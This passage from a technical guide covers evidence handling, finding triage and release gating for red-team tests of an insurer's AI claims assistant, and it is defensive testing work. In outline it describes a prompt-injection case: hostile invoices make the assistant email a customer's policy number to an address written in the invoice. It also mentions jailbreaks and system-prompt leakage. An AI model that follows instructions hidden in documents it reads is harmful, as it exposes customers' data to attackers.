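To prove that record 3 belongs to the run, the insurer supplies the record itself, *h4* and H(*h1*, *h2*). The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the one the insurer signed. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other records.

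A manifest that lists each record's hash can do this too, but the auditor needs the whole list.

| | Hashes in a Merkle proof | Size of the proof | Size of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run (1,500 records) | 11 | 352 bytes | 48 KB |
| One year (375,000 records) | 19 | 608 bytes | 12 MB |

Even 12 MB is easy to send, so the insurer can do without a tree. The saving matters for services that have to prove millions of entries to many people. VERDICT's *Cryptographic attestation* describes a digital forensics tool that chains its records, builds a tree over the chain and adds a signature at the end. It also explains that Bitcoin-based timestamps suited the tool badly because they took several hours to mature and nobody could check them without a network connection.

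### Who held the records

Chain of custody is the record of who held, read or changed a piece of evidence, and when. Digital forensics developed its rules for seized computers and phones. Two standard references are SP 800-86, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2006, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27037 from 2012.

Much of their advice carries over directly. Both have investigators make a copy, confirm by its hash that it matches the original, and keep a written account of every action. ISO/IEC 27037 asks for an identifier for each item, the people who accessed it, the times and places, the reasons, and any unavoidable changes with the name of the person responsible. For run 212, an invented custody log might begin like this:

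| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dec, 10:51 | Harness account | Wrote the records and manifest | Run 212 |
| 2 Dec, 10:52 | Publishing program | Checked the hashes and locked the files | Run 212 |
| 3 Dec, 09:20 | J. Patel, reviewer | Read 180 flagged records | Confirming hits |
| 3 Dec, 15:05 | M. Evans, developer | Received a copy of prompt 87, attempt 3 | Repairing the permission check |

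The advice about hardware doesn't apply because the insurer has no disk to seize and no use for a write blocker, a device that lets examiners read a disk without changing it. A forensic examiner can also compare the copy with a device that existed before the investigation, but the harness creates its own log, so the insurer has nothing older to compare it with. The best substitute is a record that another system made, such as the email stub's list of messages or a gateway's copy of the model calls.

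Under ISO/IEC 27037, another examiner should also be able to repeat the work and get the same result. Test logs can meet this standard when an examiner replays them through a detector made of ordinary code, but not when the examiner runs new tests against a live model. *draft-msebenzi-evidence-action* extends this idea to AI agents by proposing signed, chained records of their actions, from which an outsider could recompute every verdict without trusting the operator's software. It is an early draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards and accepts drafts from anyone.

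In US federal courts, Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy's hash matches the original's, so no witness has to appear just to authenticate the copy. The other side can still argue that the log is wrong.

### Akka's signed bundle

Few testing tools produce evidence in this sense. Akka, which sells software for building AI agents, has one that signs a bundle after every red-team run. According to Akka's *Signed evidence*, the bundle is an in-toto statement (a standard format for claims about software) inside a DSSE envelope (a standard wrapper for signed data). Because both formats are standard, an auditor can check the bundle without Akka's tools.

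The statement records the experiment, the dataset and its version, the target's build and model name, the attack styles, and a hash of the final report. It also records the version of every evaluator and judge rubric, so a changed scorer would be visible.

Akka advises users to give the bundle to an auditor as it is. The insurer should add a few things first:

- **Transcripts.** They sit in a separate folder, and Akka's list of signed fields doesn't include a hash of them. Akka does say that the bundle carries the outcome of every attempt, so an auditor might notice a changed verdict, but perhaps not a changed reply. The insurer should hash the transcripts itself.
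- **An outside timestamp.** The list doesn't include one. In the sample shown in Akka's *Reports*, the run begins at 09:07:12, but the bundle's file name contains the time 14:07:12. One is probably local time and the other UTC, but neither has a time zone.
- **A person's signature.** Akka signs with the key that the build system uses for software releases. This shows which system produced the bundle but not who took responsibility for it, and anyone who controls the build system could produce another. Akmon's *Assemble a signed evidence pack for a regulated release* adds an approval from a named operator, backed by a key.
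- **A safer folder.** Akka writes bundles to `target/`, where Maven, a common Java build tool, puts its temporary output. Maven's `clean` command deletes that folder.

Stella Ops' *Evidence Locker Bundle Packaging* describes a bundle that has hashes for every file and a place for an RFC 3161 timestamp token. Packing the same evidence twice gives identical bytes, so an auditor can rebuild the archive and compare it with the original.

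A signature on a report lets readers detect later changes, but it doesn't show that the figures were correct when signed. Akka's sample report, for example, gives a total of 140 successful attacks, while the three categories below it add up to 234. The categories may overlap, and the numbers are only sample data.

### Redaction, encryption and deletion

The more completely a harness records its tests, the more dangerous the archive becomes. A year's log of successful attacks on the claims assistant would show a reader how to attack it. The records may also contain data that nobody meant to collect.

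| Content | What to do first | Who may read the full record | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real personal data that got in by mistake | Stop the run and tell the data protection officer | The people investigating | When the investigation no longer needs it |
| A working password or access key | Replace it | Testers | Soon, though replacing it removes most of the danger |
| A jailbreak that still works, or dangerous instructions in a reply | Restrict access | Testers, and the developers repairing the fault | Keep the prompt for later tests, and cut the dangerous part of the reply once reviewers have confirmed the hit |
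| Material that is illegal to possess | Stop the run and call a lawyer | Nobody, until the lawyer advises | As the law directs |

Everyone else, including most managers, can work from the counts, the manifest and redacted records.

Ordinary redaction breaks the hash, because removing a name changes the file. The insurer can avoid this by hashing each field separately before it hashes the record:

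```
field_hash  = SHA-256(salt + field name + value)
record_hash = SHA-256(all field hashes, in a fixed order)
```

The salt is a long random value, different for every field. To redact a tester's name, the insurer removes the name and its salt but leaves the field's hash. The auditor recomputes the hashes of the visible fields and combines them with the hash left for the redacted field. The result should match the record hash in the signed manifest.

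The salt is necessary because many values are easy to guess. An eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possibilities, so a laptop could hash them all within minutes and find the match.

The insurer has to build this in before the run. If the manifest contains only hashes of whole files, the insurer can restrict access to the original and sign a statement that the redacted copy came from it, but the auditor then has to trust the statement or see the original. Redaction can also remove evidence. In the invoice attack, the address on the email proves the failure, so at least one outside reviewer needs to see it.

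Encryption protects the records if someone steals the storage. It also gives a way to delete data from a write-once store. If every record has its own encryption key, destroying the key makes all copies of that record unreadable, including the backups. The insurer must be sure it has destroyed every copy of that key, and must back up the keys it still needs.

The deleted record's hash stays in the manifest, so an auditor can see that a record once existed. The custody log should record who destroyed the key and why. If the hash came from personal data, the insurer should ask its data protection officer whether it can keep the hash.

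### Material that is illegal to keep

Most jailbreak output is legal to store, but child sexual abuse material is an exception. In the UK, the law against possessing it also covers realistic AI-generated images. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the law treats these as "pseudo-photographs", a category Parliament added in 1994. A tester who generates such an image and saves it as evidence may therefore commit one offence by making it and another by keeping it.

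This meant developers couldn't check whether their models' safeguards worked without risking prosecution. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods.

The UK has partly changed the law. Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let the government make regulations creating a defence for people it has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defence may cover the offences listed in section 112, which include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing a guide to abusing children.

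The last of these can consist entirely of text, so the law also matters to organisations that test chatbots. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explains that the government widened its original proposal to include harms such as advice on grooming.

Section 111 doesn't protect testers by itself. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, after which the government authorises each tester and may attach conditions. The government also wants to be able to fine authorised testers who break those conditions. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. An insurer is unlikely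 to be authorised. Any organisation planning such tests should confirm that the regulations are in force and that it has its own authorisation.

The United States had no comparable protection when Mithani (2025) wrote *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Arkansas exempts this kind of testing from its own law, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption, and repeated the call in an article that Newser summarised after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. Opponents worry that abusers could pose as safety testers, so Pfefferkorn would limit the exemption to a particular company's employees and contractors.

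The insurer should leave this whole category out of its tests and check ready-made prompt collections and broad scans, which may include it. If such material appears anyway, the harness should stop, and nobody should open, copy or forward the file to show a colleague.

Deleting it immediately isn't always right either. Mithani reports that US companies must keep what they report to the national clearinghouse for a year. A lawyer should decide whether to keep or delete it, and the organisation should have the lawyer's number before testing starts.

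Write-once storage makes such an accident much worse, because nobody can delete the file in compliance mode. If the assistant can produce images, or the tests cover any sexual content, the harness should hash and timestamp everything immediately but hold the files in a temporary area until a filter has checked them. The hashes and timestamps still make later changes to the records detectable.

### What the law requires of test records

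The EU's AI Act has separate rules for test records and records of live use for systems it classes as high-risk.

| | Test records | Live logs |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the Act | Annex IV, through Article 11 | Article 12 |
| What it requires | Test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's life |
| Who keeps them | The provider | The provider and the organisation using the system, each for the logs it controls |
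| For how long | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service | At least six months, unless other law says otherwise |

A company with excellent live logs may therefore still lack the test records, or vice versa. Annex IV doesn't specify a kind of signature, but it refers to responsible persons, so a build system's key alone is probably not enough. For the date, a timestamp is presumed accurate under another EU law, the eIDAS regulation, if it comes from a provider on the EU's list of qualified services. An insurer that expects to need its records in Europe should probably use such a provider.

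These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to a statement by the EU's Council reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain the duties in the table.

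Other parts of the Act still apply from earlier dates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new prohibitions and a transparency duty for older systems that generate synthetic content, both applying from 2 December 2026.

The claims assistant may not be high-risk. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the assistant does neither. It could become high-risk if the insurer later used it to help set health premiums. The insurer can sign and date test records from the early versions now with little effort, but it would be impossible to recreate them later.

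US laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of frontier models, so they place no direct duty on an insurer that only uses such a model.

Where no specific rule applies, the insurer must choose its own retention periods. European and UK data protection law sets no fixed period but forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. This limit doesn't apply to most of the test archive, because the customers in it are fake. The insurer could reasonably keep full records of confirmed weaknesses until a few years after the assistant is retired, other full records for two years, and manifests indefinitely.

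Records of attacks that worked only sometimes should be kept with records of confirmed weaknesses. Akka's report calls such attacks "unreliable evidence" and sensibly advises users to run them again before making decisions. If the second run fails, the original records may be the only proof that the attack ever worked.

If a customer sues or a regulator opens an inquiry, the insurer has to suspend deletion of anything relevant, including automatic deletion under the schedule. It should also immediately ask the model provider and any testing vendor for copies, because their retention periods may be much shorter.

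## From evidence to findings, fixes and repeat tests

The insurer's archive holds 1,500 records from one run, but the developers repairing the claims assistant need a much shorter list, with one item for each fixable fault.

### From 180 flags to five findings

The judge in the earlier example flagged 180 replies. Suppose a reviewer reads them all and rejects 69 as false alarms, leaving 111 real hits from 38 different prompts. The reviewer then uses the traces and marker strings to sort the hits by cause. All the numbers are invented.

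| Finding | Prompts | Hits | Severity | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The email permission check accepts an address that no handler has approved | 11 | 38 | Critical | Tools team |
| 2. The policy lookup doesn't check who is logged in | 8 | 27 | High | Tools team |
| 3. The document search returns another customer's papers | 3 | 9 | High | Search team |
| 4. The assistant predicts payouts | 16 | 37 | Medium | Prompt team |
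| Total | 38 | 111 | | |

The fifth finding is that the model follows instructions hidden in invoices. It rests on the same 38 records as the first finding, so adding it to the table would count them twice. It still needs its own entry because the prompt team has to fix it. Even with a working permission check, a hostile invoice could make the assistant give the customer false information.

Severity here depends on the harm and on who can cause it. The email fault comes first because an outsider can exploit it through an innocent customer. The search fault has only nine hits, but each one exposed a stranger's documents, so the low count does not lower its severity. Payout predictions are harder to rate. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports researchers' observation that harm from an AI flaw can look minor for one person and become severe at scale. One wrong payout estimate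 annoys a customer, but ten thousand could cause a serious dispute.

### What DefectDojo makes of a garak run

DefectDojo, an open-source finding tracker, can do some of this grouping automatically. Its importer for garak reads the hit log and combines all hits with the same probe, target and detector into one finding, which records the number of hits and the highest severity among them.

Suppose the insurer had run its prompts as four garak probes of its own, with one detector each:

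| Probe | Hits | Faults behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile invoices | 38 | Email permission check; model follows hidden instructions |
| Requests for other customers' data | 36 | Policy lookup (27); document search (9) |
| Payouts, through role-play | 22 | Payout rule |
| Payouts, through false authority | 15 | Payout rule |

DefectDojo would create four findings, but they would differ from the reviewer's because it groups hits by probe. This sorts them by how the testers attacked, which is often different from what is broken. The second finding combines faults that belong to two teams, so if the tools team repairs the lookup and closes the finding, the search fault disappears from the list too. The last two findings are for the same fault.

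The hit log also contains the 69 false alarms. The insurer should import a filtered copy and keep the original as evidence.

The importer sets an initial severity from the detector's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. It then raises the severity one level for attack families such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and lowers it one level for content families such as toxicity. DefectDojo notes that many garak detectors give 1.0 for any match, so most hits fall in the upper severity bands. A marker detector would give the same 1.0 for one leaked claim reference as for a complete medical file. Even a graded score usually measures the detector's confidence rather than the harm the reply could do, so a person should set the final severity.

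When a new scan is imported, DefectDojo identifies repeat findings by computing a hash from selected fields and treating findings with the same hash as duplicates. For garak, those fields are the title, which contains the probe and its goal, and the name of the scanned model. The hash excludes the description because it contains a particular prompt and reply, and the reply changes from run to run. If it were included, 250 runs a year could produce 250 copies of one finding. The hash also excludes severity because it is the highest among the hits that occurred, so one worse reply in a later run would make an existing finding look new.

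Both omissions make sense, but the key also leaves out the detector, even though the importer uses it to form the findings. If the insurer used garak's `pxd` harness, which runs every detector on every reply, a probe for insults could produce one finding for an insult and another for a leaked claim reference. Both findings would have the same title and model, so DefectDojo could mark the leak as a duplicate of the insult. The insurer could check whether its version does this with a two-line test file.

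The model name can cause the opposite problem. If it includes a version number, every finding looks new after a model update, even the permission fault, which has nothing to do with the model.

An import produces no findings when the hit log contains no hits, but also when the scan failed because the login expired. Before trusting an empty import, the insurer should check garak's full report to see how many attempts the detectors scored.

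### Weakness codes

The importer also assigns each finding a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of software defects that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains.

| garak probe family | Code | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks, hidden instructions | CWE-1427 | The prompt doesn't let the model tell user input from the developer's instructions |
| Cross-site scripting | CWE-79 | A web page includes unsafe input |
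| Replay of training data, divergence | CWE-200 | The system exposes sensitive information |
| Everything else | CWE-1426 | The application doesn't check the model's output properly |

The insurer's own probes would fall into the last row, which is the worst one. MITRE's *CWE-1426* marks that row's code as "discouraged" for real vulnerabilities, partly because people often misinterpret it. GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists only three public vulnerabilities that use the code, compared with 29 for CWE-1427 in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

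Findings labelled CWE-1427 also need checking. DefectDojo's importer assigns this code to both jailbreaks and indirect injection, but MITRE's *CWE-1427* cautions that these may have a different root cause. DefectDojo describes its mapping as a starting point.

More ordinary codes fit the claims assistant better. The policy lookup is a case of missing authorization, CWE-862, which is included in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026. The email check exists but gives the wrong answer, which is CWE-863 in the full CWE list. A developer who receives CWE-862 will open the permission code instead of rewriting the prompt, as they probably would with CWE-1427.

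### PyRIT results in the same tracker

DefectDojo's *PyRIT* describes a simpler rule, in which each imported attack result becomes one finding, titled with the attack strategy and the objective. A successful attack gets High severity, an undetermined result gets Low because a person still has to read the conversation, and an infrastructure error gets Info. DefectDojo doesn't import attacks that the target refused, so the tracker alone doesn't have enough data to calculate a success rate.

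PyRIT has no severity field, and DefectDojo does not infer one from the objective because that "would be grading the tester's prose". It keeps the harm categories as tags instead. This is reasonable, but a guessed payout and a policy number sent to a stranger both get a High rating. Undetermined conversations also appear near the bottom of a list sorted by severity, even though one of them could contain the worst failure of the run.

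The deduplication key is the title plus the tool's own ID for the finding. If that ID is new for every attack, 20 successful conversations about payouts become 20 findings, and a repeat run adds more. Rewording the objective changes the title, which also creates duplicates.

DefectDojo also won't match the two tools' results with each other. DefectDojo's *HiddenLayer* explains that the software does not deduplicate findings imported under different scan types, so a permission fault that both garak and PyRIT find appears at least twice. Security researchers suggested to Longpre and colleagues that reporting systems compare the meaning of reports to catch near-duplicates. That would help with 30 paraphrases of one attack, but not with two unrelated attacks that exploit the same missing check. The insurer would do better to treat imported findings as raw material and link each one to the reviewer's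 five findings.

### What a category label tells a reader

Security reports often label findings with categories from several lists. OWASP's Top 10 covers kinds of risk, MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do to AI systems, and CWE classifies the defects that make attacks possible. *Prompt Injection*, an entry in an independent catalogue, maps this attack to six CWE codes, so a developer given only the label "prompt injection" has at least six possible defects to consider.

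The lists are still unsettled. MITRE acknowledges that it is still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) call for clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses. In the meantime, labels are useful for comparing reports from different tools and looking up known defences.

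These tags are poor evidence of coverage, because developers attach them to the tests in advance. In an example from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) documentation, a garak probe for bullying carries a toxicity tag. The tag identifies the kind of problem the probe is meant to find, but doesn't measure how thorough the test is. If the insurer ran only 30 Base64 prompts and the assistant resisted them, a dashboard could show prompt injection as tested with no failures, even though the assistant had never received a hostile invoice.

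A proper coverage statement describes the tests run under each label, as in "Prompt injection: We uploaded 60 invoices through the portal, made five attempts with each, and checked the results against the email stub. We did not test attacks through incoming email or web pages."

### A report that someone else can reproduce

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most had a field for only the model's name or left further details to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the location and how the user accessed the model, since the same model may be available through a website, an API and another company's product.

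The insurer's report on its first finding might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Expected | The assistant emails only the address on file, unless a handler approves another |
| Observed | It sent customer A's policy number to an address in an invoice |
| Frequency | 38 of 55 attempts, with 11 invoices; results for each invoice attached |
| System | Application 5.2.1; `claims-model-2026-11-03`; customer portal, test copy; 2 December 2026 |
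| Steps | Log in as customer A, upload invoice 87, confirm that the search finds it, ask for a summary, check the email stub |
| Comparison | Ordinary invoices: no emails in 55 attempts |
| Evidence | Run 212, with trace IDs and file hashes |
| Likely cause | The permission check never looks for a handler's approval |

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that flaw reports include figures on how often the bad output appears. Without them, a developer might try the attack once, see nothing wrong and close the report. Here, a single attempt would show nothing wrong about 31% of the time.

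The model's provider, an outside vendor, needs a different package because it can't log in to the claims portal. It needs the system prompt, invoice text, tool definitions and sampling settings to repeat the model calls, and the request IDs to find the original calls in its own logs.

Exact times matter because hosted services often don't show customers a version number. Affected versions are easier to identify in ordinary software. For example, an October 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the GitLab releases affected by a prompt-injection flaw, such as 19.4 before 19.4.2, so customers can check whether they have one of them.

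### Public databases and disclosure

Garak can convert its results for AVID, which collects reports of AI failures. The command in garak's *report (AVID)* takes the full report file, whereas DefectDojo's importer needs the hit log:

```
python3 -m garak -r garak.<run-id>.report.jsonl
```

This writes a second file with results for each probe. *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, by Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, had users submit that file through a web form. According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, AVID's Python package can now read garak results directly.

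AVID entries are summaries, so they may leave out what a developer needs to investigate. One record reports that the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 215 of 256 checks on a probe for hidden instructions, but the count doesn't identify the 41 replies that failed. An entry also doesn't prove that a model has a flaw. In another record, the same model passed 255 of 256 checks with one detector and all 256 with another.

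AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which covers one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. Majumdar explains that AVID added 277 reports in its 2026 rebuild but has paused new vulnerability records because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The insurer has little reason to publish its own application's faults there. A weakness in a model that many companies use is more suitable for publication.

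Longpre and Appel proposed a standard flaw report and a coordination centre in 2025, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. FLARE-AI puts part of this proposal into practice. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can send to several organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it as a demo on 1 July 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*), when only a few recipients accepted reports directly. Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, which can alert other affected vendors and issue a CVE number, the standard identifier for a public vulnerability (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*).

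Jailbreaks are harder to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to offer a concrete way to report them. Both companies require confidentiality agreements in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks doesn't require one. Before submitting anything, the insurer should check whether the terms would stop it from warning another provider or explaining the fault to a regulator.

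### Turning a finding into a release gate

Once the developers have a fix, the finding can become a release gate, an automated test that every new version must pass before deployment. The best gate for the email fault is a script that sends one forged request with an unapproved address directly to the permission check, without involving the model. The test passes if the check refuses the request.

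The fifth finding, that the model follows instructions in invoices, needs many attempts. A fault that appears one time in 20 passes ten independent attempts with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To catch it with 95% probability, the insurer needs enough attempts, *n*, to bring 0.95ⁿ down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

which means 59 attempts.

| How often the fault appears | Chance of passing ten attempts | Attempts needed to catch it 95% of the time |
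|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 11% | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2,995 |

A detector that misses a tenth of the failures raises 59 to 66.

At one request every two seconds, 59 attempts take two minutes. Running all 38 prompts 59 times each produces 2,242 responses and takes 75 minutes, 1.5 times as long as the usual run. The gate can stop at the first confirmed failure, so a bad version usually takes less time to test than a good one. The insurer could run the forged request and a few model tests after every code change, and the full set before each release. MITRE also recommends testing whenever the model or its weights change. A provider may make such a change when the insurer has no release planned, so the full set also needs to run on a regular schedule.

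Developers call a test flaky when it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Either an intermittent fault or a bad detector can cause this. The judge from the earlier example wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. Over 59 harmless replies, it has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm, which would make a fully repaired assistant fail the gate. The email stub avoids this problem. For the payout rule, a person should confirm each flag before it blocks a release.

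Teams often rerun a flaky test until it passes. With ten attempts per run and up to three runs, a test for a fault that appears in 1 in 20 attempts will pass 94% of the time despite the fault. Only infrastructure errors, which Microsoft keeps separate in RAMPART, justify another run.

Requiring zero hits to pass may be unrealistic for payout predictions. The insurer could instead allow at most two confirmed hits in 100 attempts. A version with a true hit rate of 1% would then pass 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would pass 12% of the time. The insurer should set the limit before it sees the results, because deadline pressure could otherwise influence the choice.

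### Fixes that block only the recorded wording

The gate should first run on the old version, where it ought to fail. If it passes there, it isn't testing the fault.

A new version can also pass the repeat test without fixing the underlying flaw. If a developer blocked `parts@shop.example` or a distinctive phrase from invoice 87, the recorded attack would fail in all 59 runs, but an attack using a slightly different invoice would still succeed.

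MITRE's entry on CWE-1427 describes a joke-telling assistant that has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when a user asks. The first repair adds an instruction to refuse such requests, which works only if the model follows it however the user phrases the question. The second repair removes the token from the prompt, so the model has no token to reveal. The insurer should likewise both tell the model to ignore addresses in invoices and make the permission check refuse them, but rely only on the permission check.

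The reviewer can detect a narrow fix by giving the developers six of the 11 hostile invoices and holding back the other five. If the new version resists the six but follows instructions in the other five, the developers have blocked particular wording without fixing the underlying fault. The reviewer should replace the held-back invoices once developers have seen them, and can use a fuzzer to produce new variants. Spreading 59 attempts over many invoices is better than sending one invoice 59 times, because a narrow fix might block that invoice but not others. Like the main test set, the gate needs ordinary requests, in this case harmless invoices.

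The finding can be closed when the permission check refuses the forged request, the attacks in the held-back invoices fail and the assistant still summarises ordinary invoices. Its absence from the latest scan isn't enough, because a scan that tries a prompt five times has a 77% chance of missing a fault that appears one time in 20. A tracker that automatically closes missing findings would keep closing and reopening this one.

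## Building, buying or combining tools

For almost every step described so far, the insurer could write its own code, use open-source software or pay a supplier. It should probably choose separately for each step, because a supplier that offers excellent attacks may offer a poor log store.

### Seven separate choices

The table gives the best argument for each option.

| Layer | Build it | Use open source | Buy it |
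|---|---|---|---|
| Attack library | Only the insurer knows its own rules and documents | Anyone can read and reuse hundreds of ready-made attacks | Someone else writes new attacks every month |
| Harness | It can fit an unusual login or upload process | Other users have already found many of the bugs | Scheduling and conversation handling come ready-made |
| Detectors | The email stub and marker strings rarely raise false alarms | The insurer can read the code and measure the errors | A supplier can spread the cost of labelling replies over many customers |
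| Log store | Sensitive records stay on the insurer's own systems | Standard formats make it easier to switch tools | The supplier handles search, logins and backups |
| Evidence controls | Hashing and signing take a few standard commands | Auditors can check standard formats with their own software | An outside party can hold a timestamp or hash that the insurer can't change |
| Finding tracker | It can match an unusual approval process | DefectDojo already imports garak and PyRIT results | The developers may already use one, such as Jira |
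| Human testers | Staff know how claims work | Free guides let staff learn the methods | Outsiders bring new ideas and have no stake in the release date |

The insurer has the strongest reason to build its own tools where the answer depends on its own business. No supplier's library contains its repair invoices, and an email stub shows where an email went at least as well as any judge model. The invoice test cases and the stub should both take days to write.

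Building a harness from scratch is a poor choice because connecting, retrying and recording errors work much the same way for everyone, and mistakes are hard to notice. For example, an expired login can look like a refusal. An existing harness can also run the ordinary customer requests, as Microsoft's *Behavioral Probe* describes for RAMPART.

The best finding tracker is usually the one the developers already use every day. The outside timestamp is the only item in the table that the insurer can't produce itself.

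These choices affect one another. In CSET's example, a bank's red team can use lockpicks to test the doors, but the lockpicks may get in the way if the plan is to fool the staff. If the insurer buys a platform that only sends chat messages, no detector or log store will help it find out what a hostile invoice does.

### What a platform adds

A steady supply of new attack prompts may be the best reason to buy a tool, because public prompts become less useful over time. Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition* reports that CalypsoAI, a testing company, runs more than 10,000 new attack prompts against systems each month. The insurer's testers couldn't write nearly that many.

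CalypsoAI turns the results into a risk score. The prompts keep changing, so a customer who wants to compare scores from month to month needs the supplier to run a fixed set of prompts alongside the new ones.

Much of the rest of what customers pay for is administrative. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists the features that the paid Enterprise edition adds to the free one, including continuous monitoring, single sign-on, detailed permissions, a shared dashboard and guaranteed support. These are useful to the insurer, which has to control access to its archive and repair its adapters.

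Some platforms track multi-turn conversations automatically, as Palo Alto Networks' *Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities* describes. Testers still have to specify whether the application stores the conversation history itself and, if so, where to find the session identifier.

### What buyers can't inspect

Suppliers measure their attack libraries in different units, so buyers can't compare the counts directly. CrowdStrike (2026) counts more than 100 attack strategies in Dreadnode, a testing product it is buying. Zscaler (2025) counts over 5,000 attack simulations in SPLX, and Anaconda counts more than 300 attack categories in Enkrypt AI. One strategy can produce thousands of prompts, and 5,000 simulations could be 50 ideas, each worded 100 ways.

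Published results can be just as hard to interpret. In August 2026, Anaconda (2026) reported that Enkrypt AI had scanned 25,000 MCP servers in two months and found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities, affecting 73% of the servers. On its product page, Anaconda lists 103,000 vulnerabilities across 64,000 servers, with 48% of servers affected. The figures may cover different periods or use different definitions of a vulnerability, but Anaconda doesn't explain the difference on either page.

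Buyers can't interpret an accuracy figure unless they know what data it was measured on. Check Point (2025) reports detection rates above 98% and false positive rates below 0.5% for the AI security company Lakera, but doesn't name the test data. Even at exactly those rates, if one customer message in 1,000 were an attack, a filter would flag about five harmless messages for every attack it caught.

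Human review can also change the reported results. CrowdStrike describes a feature that lets reviewers reclassify Dreadnode's findings and adjust their severity, after which the dashboard recalculates its totals. The insurer should ask for a demonstration in which a reviewer changes one verdict and then exports both the original and revised versions.

### Who owns the testing tools

Large security companies have bought many of the specialists. SentinelOne announced in August 2025 that it would buy Prompt Security, which makes Prompt Fuzzer. On 16 September, Check Point announced that it had agreed to buy Lakera. On 29 September, F5 (2025) completed its purchase of CalypsoAI and introduced F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team. Zscaler announced on 3 November that it had bought SPLX, and Red Hat announced on 16 December that it had bought Chatterbox Labs, which tests models and makes guardrails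 (filters around a live system).

On 9 March 2026, the model developer OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents at work (OpenAI, 2026). Anaconda, which distributes Python packages, announced the purchase of Enkrypt AI on 4 August. On 3 November, CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy Dreadnode and said it expects to complete the purchase in the quarter ending in January 2027. Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026) reports a price of about $95 million, citing the Wall Street Journal, and about $400 million more for the tracing company Fiddler AI.

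Buyers still have many vendors to choose from. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025) listed 457 as of October 2026, though it covers every kind of AI security and Prompt Security is itself a vendor. Any of these vendors could be acquired during a three-year contract. SecurityWeek counted 13 security deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024.

When a vendor is sold, the promises made to its customers tend to cover only current arrangements. Anaconda said that Enkrypt AI's existing products, plans and support had not changed, but in the same paragraph it announced work on a unified platform, with details to follow. Prompt Security told its customers it would continue as an "independent AI security platform". A contract protects customers better than such promises if it fixes the price, requires notice of a sale, and lets customers leave afterwards with all their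 data.

### When the tester also sells the defence

Zscaler, Check Point, F5, SentinelOne and CrowdStrike all sell products that protect live systems, which gives them a conflict of interest when they scan a customer's system for faults. Before the customer buys such a product, finding many faults helps to sell it, but afterwards it makes the product look bad. This is a reason to check their results, though it isn't evidence that any of them has skewed a test.

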